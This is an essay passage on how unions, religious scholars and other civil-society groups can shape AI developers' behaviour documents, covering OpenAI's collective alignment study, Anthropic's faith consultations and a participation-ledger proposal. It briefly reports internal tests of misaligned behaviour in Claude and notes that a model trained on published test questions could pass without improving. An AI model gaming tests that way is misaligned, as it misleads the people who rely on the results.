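European law deals with this problem directly in one area, the reporting of illegal content online. Platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", and groups must show they are independent of the platforms to get that status. Renaissance Numérique points out that some groups may have to find other income to qualify. Governments could set the same condition for groups that sit on AI committees, but unless they also replaced the lost income, the main effect might be fewer groups.

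### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also burden groups it does not fund. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, several of them over its plan to change its corporate structure. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a youth-founded AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a subpoena. It covered his messages about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had supported and OpenAI had lobbied to weaken.

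Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was paying the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin and Johnston denied taking money from him.

Asking who funds a campaign group is reasonable, and Musk had given $10 million to another critic of OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute, a decade earlier. But demanding a list of journalists and messages about a state law goes well beyond that question. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that it did not seem great. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover his group. The Teamsters could hand such a demand to their legal department, but dealing with one can take an organisation of a few people much of a year,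 whether or not the company means to intimidate anyone. Groups that publish their donors in advance would at least give a company less of an excuse for such demands.

### Forty years of reporting to a UN committee

International Women's Rights Action Watch (IWRAW) is an example of what it takes to keep translation going. Activists and scholars founded it around the 1985 UN women's conference in Nairobi to help women's groups use the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, and based it at the University of Minnesota. Governments that ratify the convention must report on themselves to a committee of 23 experts, normally every four years. In the early years, the committee had little other information and no formal role for outside groups. IWRAW informally sent committee members independent information and taught local groups to write "shadow reports" that answered the official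 ones.

A sister organisation, IWRAW Asia Pacific, started in Kuala Lumpur in 1993. From 1997 it ran a programme called From Global to Local for activists whose countries were due for review. It trained them in what the treaty requires and brought them to the session to brief the experts and watch their governments answer questions. The activists then took the committee's recommendations home and pressed their governments to act on them.

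The arrangement has lasted partly because of features that IWRAW did not create. The convention's text stays the same, so an activist who learns it in one decade can still teach it in the next. Each government has to return to the committee, so a group can hold it to its earlier promises. The committee eventually gave non-governmental groups regular time to speak. IWRAW itself contributed staff who knew both the committee's habits and the local groups. That staff took years to build and depended on grants throughout.

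The committee cannot force a government to do anything, and nobody knows how much national law would have changed without the shadow reports. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who observed the committee's sessions and women's organisations in several countries, called the intermediaries translators. She thought they were powerful because they controlled what each side heard, but open to distrust because neither side could be sure of their loyalty. AIDS activists on research committees faced much the same suspicion. The translators also had to describe local problems in the treaty's terms to get a hearing, which could leave out parts of those problems.

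A union or church that tried to do this with an AI developer's behaviour document would find it easier to start, since the document is much shorter than a country's laws. But the developer can rewrite it at any time, and faces no scheduled hearing where it must explain what it did about the last round of complaints.

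## Public input to decisions on how AI models behave

Developers can change the documents that set out how their models should behave without consulting anyone, but some have sought public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements, and the organisers turned the popular ones into a constitution that overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own.

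Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and maths tests, and the model with the public's rules showed less bias on a test that covered nine social characteristics. That model was only an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3. This was a small result, but outsiders can trace it. Participants had only voted to agree, disagree or pass on one-line rules, which did not require them to think about a rule's drawbacks.

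### OpenAI's exercise, step by step

OpenAI was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it released a new version of its Model Spec in February 2025. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes the full study, in which people judged a chatbot's answers instead of voting on rules.

Staff first picked twelve headings in the Model Spec that reasonable people could disagree about, such as "Avoid overstepping" and "Refuse neutrally and succinctly", and wrote questions from imaginary users based on them. One user asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Another, a manager, asks how to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued.

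OpenAI then recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 questions, with four possible answers to each question. A model had written most of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and scored a list of criteria, to which they could add their own.

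A program called the Model Spec Ranker, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure has three limitations. It measures agreement between people and one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI warns that another model might interpret the text differently. The ranker had also been trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec, which probably made it more likely to agree with people. Finally, participants could choose only among the answers they were shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferences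 of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of 21 models. OpenAI had instructed its model to imagine different viewpoints, which should have helped, but participants could not rank a view first if the model had not included it.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into draft rules in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The automated method missed that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but a researcher can't read the explanations of a million people.

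Finally, OpenAI staff weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the rankings could not show. The higher a rule stands in the Model Spec's order of authority, the less likely OpenAI is to change it in response to public input. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of the adopted changes. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate particular people or groups. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any politician, party or campaign.

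That change made an existing permission clearer. Participants had less success when they wanted something the Spec did not allow. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists two such requests. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular readers, and OpenAI refused because of the risk that it could be used to target individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product work.

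OpenAI was probably right to refuse the first request, because a person comparing four answers on a screen has no reason to think about a campaign sending a different message to each of ten million voters. But that reason for overruling the participants came from the design of the exercise. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged answers without weighing one principle against another, for instance by considering erotica without considering children's safety. It also lists the small sample, the English requirement and its own choice of questions as limits, and accepts that people who cannot follow a largely automated process may not see it as legitimate.

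OpenAI also admits that it never showed participants the final proposals. It could have, because it later contacted many of them again. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report that 685 of the original participants returned for a second study, alongside 297 new people from 31 countries. They ranked new answers to 140 of the questions, but did not comment on the wording of any rule.

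In the second study, Hitzig and colleagues built a scoring system from criteria that participants had written and rated. Its preferences between answers matched an individual participant's a little over 60 percent of the time and the group's combined ranking about 75 percent of the time, so it predicted the group better than the people in it. The researchers also cut the criteria for each question from about 15 to four at most, and they acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants' conflicting criteria included explaining the Islamic context and leaving out religious commentary, but the short list mentions neither. A Senegalese women's group might well have had a view on whether to discuss religion, and on whether the question should have been about advantages.

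OpenAI's exercise did moderately well on influence and poorly on understanding, the two tests of public input. Outsiders can compare the old and new wording and read why OpenAI rejected the two popular requests. However, participants never learned which decisions were open or what downsides each option might have.

### Anthropic's meetings with religious and cultural groups

Anthropic's more recent consultations have involved far fewer people and much longer conversations. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah began contacting religious thinkers in the autumn of 2025, according to *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report by Elizabeth Dias published in The Salt Lake Tribune. In late March 2026, the company hosted about 15 Christian leaders at its headquarters for two days (Business Report, 2026). A meeting in late April included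 Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company had held conversations with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups by May. The company wanted to learn how good character forms and holds up under pressure, and hoped the conversations might influence Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for. It said it did not want to align Claude with any single tradition.

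Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that Anthropic first explained its models in everyday language at her meeting. The religious leaders then responded, on questions from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot (ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026)), so each side explained its views to the other, at least within the meeting.

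In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure to do wrong. This led Anthropic's researchers to give Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before actions with serious consequences, and often noted its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

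Anthropic has not said by how much it fell. It also does not yet know whether the reminder helped or whether Claude just benefited from pausing, which it could test with a tool that returns a blank note. Still, few consultations on AI have produced such a specific result. The scholars supplied an analogy that engineers would probably not have thought of but could test within months.

Participants' accounts of the meetings differ. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, thought the company was sincere but recalled some awkward sessions and "a question of what do we do with this information" (Scientific American, *The pope is warning about AI*). Jenna Nicholas, a Bahá'í and venture capitalist, wrote an enthusiastic column about the April meeting, *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (Religion News Service, 2026). She recalled a discussion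 of how to train the model to reduce loneliness rather than worsen it, and saw a lesson for investors.

Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar from Israel who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, noticed over dinner that Anthropic's staff seemed to relate to Claude as a conscious being. Dias interviewed 20 of the religious and philosophical thinkers involved. Many had arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings and left willing to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. Some thought the company was quite concerned with protecting Claude. The meeting was meant to bring moral ideas into the company, but it also spread the company's ideas to the participants. That is not necessarily sinister, since scholars change their minds when they learn things, but the company controlled most of the evidence they heard, and Lupia's outside checks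 on a speaker were mostly missing.

Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company required them to keep key parts of many conversations private. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to protect unpublished research, but these restrictions meant that a participant who heard something alarming or implausible about Claude might be unable to ask an independent expert about it.

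Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea that a company can extract moral principles from religions and combine them. Many traditions are not mainly systems of ethics, and he thinks treating religion as a rule book favours faiths with scriptures, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. This criticism applies more to Sam Altman, who suggested that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, than to Anthropic, which said it was asking how character forms. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks judging companies by what they do and what their business rewards may be more useful than judging them by whether their leaders mean well. She also worries that religious language about AI makes it harder to argue with and gives leaders more power over followers.

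Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, published an essay arguing that Anthropic asks what Claude should become but has no comparable account of what Claude's users should still be able to do for themselves. Its author asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether using Claude improves people's thinking even when they no longer have its help. Clark said the company had not measured this. The objection is a good one and resembles Wynne's about who chooses the question. Schools and religious orders have much experience teaching people to manage without the teacher, and Anthropic could have asked them about that.

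### Whether invited scholars speak for anyone

Most of Anthropic's guests are only partly intermediaries. Ethics professors have students and readers but no members who can remove them. Green was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Greg Cootsona, another participant, runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics. Nicholas belongs to the Bahá'í community but wrote about her own impressions.

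A few guests had a stronger claim to be intermediaries. Dias reports that one was an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, a senior leader whose teaching church members listen to. But he could not share everything he heard, so he could only partly serve as an intermediary.

Anthropic has not listed the traditions it consulted. In Saward's terms, the company has made a claim on behalf of more than 15 groups that cannot easily accept or reject it, because an ordinary Sikh or Baptist may not know who attended or what they said. The invited scholars are better described as expert advisers than as representatives. Their advice can be very useful, as the reminder tool suggests, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the consent of everyone who shares their faith.

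This could change fairly easily if religious bodies chose their own delegates, the delegates reported back to them on everything except narrowly defined technical secrets, and Anthropic published what it changed or declined to change. Olah seems open to wider involvement. At the Vatican's presentation of the Pope's encyclical on AI, he asked for more from religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments (Anthropic).

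### Discord, Amsterdam and California

Some developers have worked with civil society groups on particular products. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which defends civil liberties, developed a method for this between 2022 and 2025 with the consultancy SocietyInside and more than 300 people and organisations. The method requires a purpose that goes beyond the developer's own interests, a fair process that starts early enough to influence decisions, and a visible effect that the developer reports back to participants.

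ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* describes two trials of a method for involving civil society. The chat platform Discord used it while developing automated safety tools, with a focus on teenagers. The City of Amsterdam used it to involve residents in designing "scan bikes", which carry an image-recognition system for public spaces. ECNL reports that the Amsterdam trial led to "concrete system changes" and more trust in the city's willingness to act on feedback, but it does not specify those changes or identify any at Discord.

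ECNL concludes that involving people early makes the system more likely to reflect their values. That is plausible, but two trials without a comparison case can't confirm it, and ECNL is judging its own method. Neither trial involved the general behaviour of a large model, which is a harder problem because the users include nearly everyone. ECNL says it might try its method on agents next.

California also held a public consultation on AI in 2026. Unlike a company, a state can turn the answers into laws that apply to every developer doing business there, as California's ban on chatbot toys does. Laws are poorly suited to deciding how a chatbot should phrase a reply about a missed pill, so residents' views are likely to count for more on questions a legislature can settle, such as who pays for harm or which products need testing before sale.

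### Random selection or organised groups

Organisers of a public consultation have to decide whom to ask. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, makes a well-known case for choosing participants by lot. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections favour people who are unusually rich, confident or well connected, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of governing. She also thinks large and varied groups often solve problems better than small groups of similar experts, because their members make different mistakes. Landemore helped oversee a French citizens' convention on the end of life in 2022 and 2023, where 184 people chosen by lot deliberated over nine weekends. About three-quarters of them favoured allowing some form of assisted dying, and the lower house of parliament first passed a bill on it in 2025.

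Selection by lot guards against the lopsided turnout of *GM Nation?* and prevents a company from choosing participants who favor it. OpenAI's 1,000 participants came from many countries, but they had opted in, so they were not a random sample of any population.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the Northwestern University philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that panel members learn a great deal and may change their minds, but other citizens have not learned the same things. To accept the panel's verdict, those other citizens would have to defer to people they did not choose and cannot hold to account. Union members, by contrast, can at least vote against the officers who speak for them.

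A lottery also tends to leave out small groups. If home-care workers make up 1 percent of adults, a random panel of 100 people would contain one on average, and more than a third of such panels would contain none. The panel could hear from home-care workers as witnesses, but somebody would have to choose them. A panel also disbands when it finishes, so it cannot check six months later whether the company kept its promise, refuse to buy a product or pay a lawyer.

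The argument against consulting organised groups is that they mostly speak for people who have already joined one. Their leaders may hold stronger views than their members, as some AIDS activists admitted, and their members' jobs may depend on the outcome, as the asbestos miners' jobs did.

The two methods have opposite faults, so it makes sense to combine them. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as chair. When it considered abortion, it heard from experts and from 17 advocacy groups on different sides before its members voted. A referendum followed in 2018. The groups contributed arguments and experience, and people with no prior commitment weighed them. A union could also hold a lottery among its own members, which would reach those who never come to meetings.

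How much weight each method deserves depends on the question. Almost everyone has a stake in whether chatbots should write tailored political messages, and few people have special experience of it, so a large random panel seems the better judge once it has heard the drawbacks. Home carers know much more than the public about what goes wrong with medicines at night, so their union should have a larger say in decisions about that. But patients bear the risk, and a vote of carers alone would leave them out.

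### The participation ledger

Neither method helps much if nobody can trace what happened to the advice. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a shared record that links each contribution to what the developer did with it.

In Mushkani's example, people at a planning workshop notice that an image generator keeps drawing public squares without continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger records their complaint, the terms on which they agreed to its use, and any payment. The developer changes the system and links the change to the complaint. It also adds a test consisting of prompts and a marking scheme, and records the results before and after the change. Staff run the test again on every new version to check that the paths are still there.

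The ledger also has "capability vouchers", which let an authorised community representative ask for a function to be paused or limited until it passes the test. A "participation credit" records that a contributed test has been useful again, for example by catching a fault, so that the organisation can pay the people who supplied it. Vouchers work only where an organisation has agreed to honour them. A city could write them into its contract with a vendor, but the vouchers would not bind the company that trained the underlying model.

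Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects that had involved residents, to see what a ledger of public input could already record. Three projects partly documented the links between contributions and changes, and one did not document them at all. Only one gave its terms of payment. These projects took participation seriously, so ordinary ones probably keep worse records.

No public body has yet used the ledger over time, and it has obvious risks. It records the developer's claim about what changed because of a contribution, which may be wrong. The record can expose participants to retaliation, and a permanent log conflicts with their right to withdraw. People might submit poor tests to collect credits, and organisations might fill in every field without giving up any power. The repeatable test is the most valuable part because it works even if the developer's account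 of its motives is wrong. It is also simple enough to use without the rest.

### A worked example (author's analysis)

Suppose a developer repeats OpenAI's exercise to decide whether its chatbot should answer home-care workers' questions about medicine doses or refer them to a pharmacist. A home-care union with 12,000 members and a consumer group for patients and their families take part. The example is the author's own, and its figures are invented. Costs are calculated at $400 a day for the groups' staff, $600 a day for a pharmacist and $25 an hour for participants.

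| Step in OpenAI's exercise | What the groups add | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff choose the cases | 200 real questions from carers | $9,000 (15 staff days, 5 pharmacist days) |
| People rank the answers | Two evenings on the trade-offs for 300 people | $47,500 ($37,500 in pay, $10,000 for pharmacists, rooms and materials) |
| A model compares the rankings with the behaviour document | Separate results for carers and families | $800 (2 staff days) |
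| Staff and a model draft the rule | Half an hour with each participant on the draft | $4,950 ($3,750 in pay, 3 staff days) |
| Reviewers adopt, postpone or reject it | A written promise of reasons, and someone to follow it up | $2,000 (5 staff days) |
| None: OpenAI's exercise ended here | 40 test questions for each new version, four times a year | $4,000 (4 staff days, 4 pharmacist days) |

OpenAI's staff chose their test cases by starting from the headings of their own document, so they tested only questions that the document already raised. An engineer might ask for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, while a carer is more likely to ask, "She was sick 20 minutes after her tablet. Do I give her another?" The union collects such questions for a month and a pharmacist sorts them. The union might pick the questions that make the chatbot look worst, so the developer should draw an equal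 number from its own logs and publish the two sets of results separately. The questions could also reveal a patient's identity, or show that a carer broke her employer's rules, so the union has to remove names before anyone else sees them.

*Explaining the trade-offs.* The union draws 200 members by lot, and the consumer group recruits 100 patients and relatives. Participants learn that of every 1,000 questions asked at night, direct answers lead to four harmful doses, while referral leaves 60 patients in pain until the pharmacy opens. People who saw only the answers would probably prefer the direct one. After a short quiz on the figures, participants rank the answers. Whoever presents the figures may influence the rankings, so a random half hears them from a pharmacist and the other half from a union officer. If the two halves rank the answers very differently, the speaker probably had more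 influence than the facts. The developer might have no error rates to give, which would itself be important for the groups to learn before the exercise starts.

An average can hide disagreement among the people who know most. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 participants in an exercise like OpenAI's are carers. If they agree with the behaviour document 30 percent of the time and everyone else agrees 83 percent of the time, the overall figure is still about 80 percent. Asking for separate results takes almost no effort, but there is a risk of reading too much into them, since a gap of a few points among 50 people means very little.

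Suppose the developer drafts a rule that the chatbot may explain what a label means but must refer any question about repeating or skipping a dose to a pharmacist. The same 300 people then see the draft next to three answers it would change, and say whether it reflects what they meant. OpenAI skipped this step. Checking the draft might delay the rule by several weeks, and by then the developer may have a new model. Carers and families may also disagree, with carers wanting a quick answer and families wanting caution. If so, the groups should send in both views, because a compromise negotiated between their officers would hide a disagreement the developer needs to know about.

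Before anyone takes part, the developer promises in writing to publish its reason for each request it refuses and the evidence that would change its mind. This is not an unreasonable request, since OpenAI gave reasons without such a promise and the Dutch cabinet gave reasons from five ministers in 1985. A developer can still cite "safety" to avoid explaining a refusal, and it sometimes has a legitimate reason not to explain how people get around its safeguards. The groups might also treat every refusal as bad faith, which would make the next developer less willing to take part. If a developer won't make the promise, the union can ask home-care agencies to require it before they buy the software.

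The groups keep 40 of the 200 questions as a test, record in a ledger the rule they led to, and run the test on each new version of the chatbot. If the chatbot starts recommending second doses again, an agency that has agreed to vouchers can switch off the chatbot's medicine answers until the developer fixes the fault. The groups should keep half of the test questions secret, because the developer could train its model on published questions and pass without improving.

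The additions cost about $68,000 in the first year, less than $6 for each member of the union. A small consumer group with a budget of $500,000 could not pay that alone, since it would take about a seventh of the budget. The developer could easily afford it, but the groups would then depend on the company they were checking. An independent foundation could hold the developer's money and release it on a fixed schedule, whatever the groups concluded.
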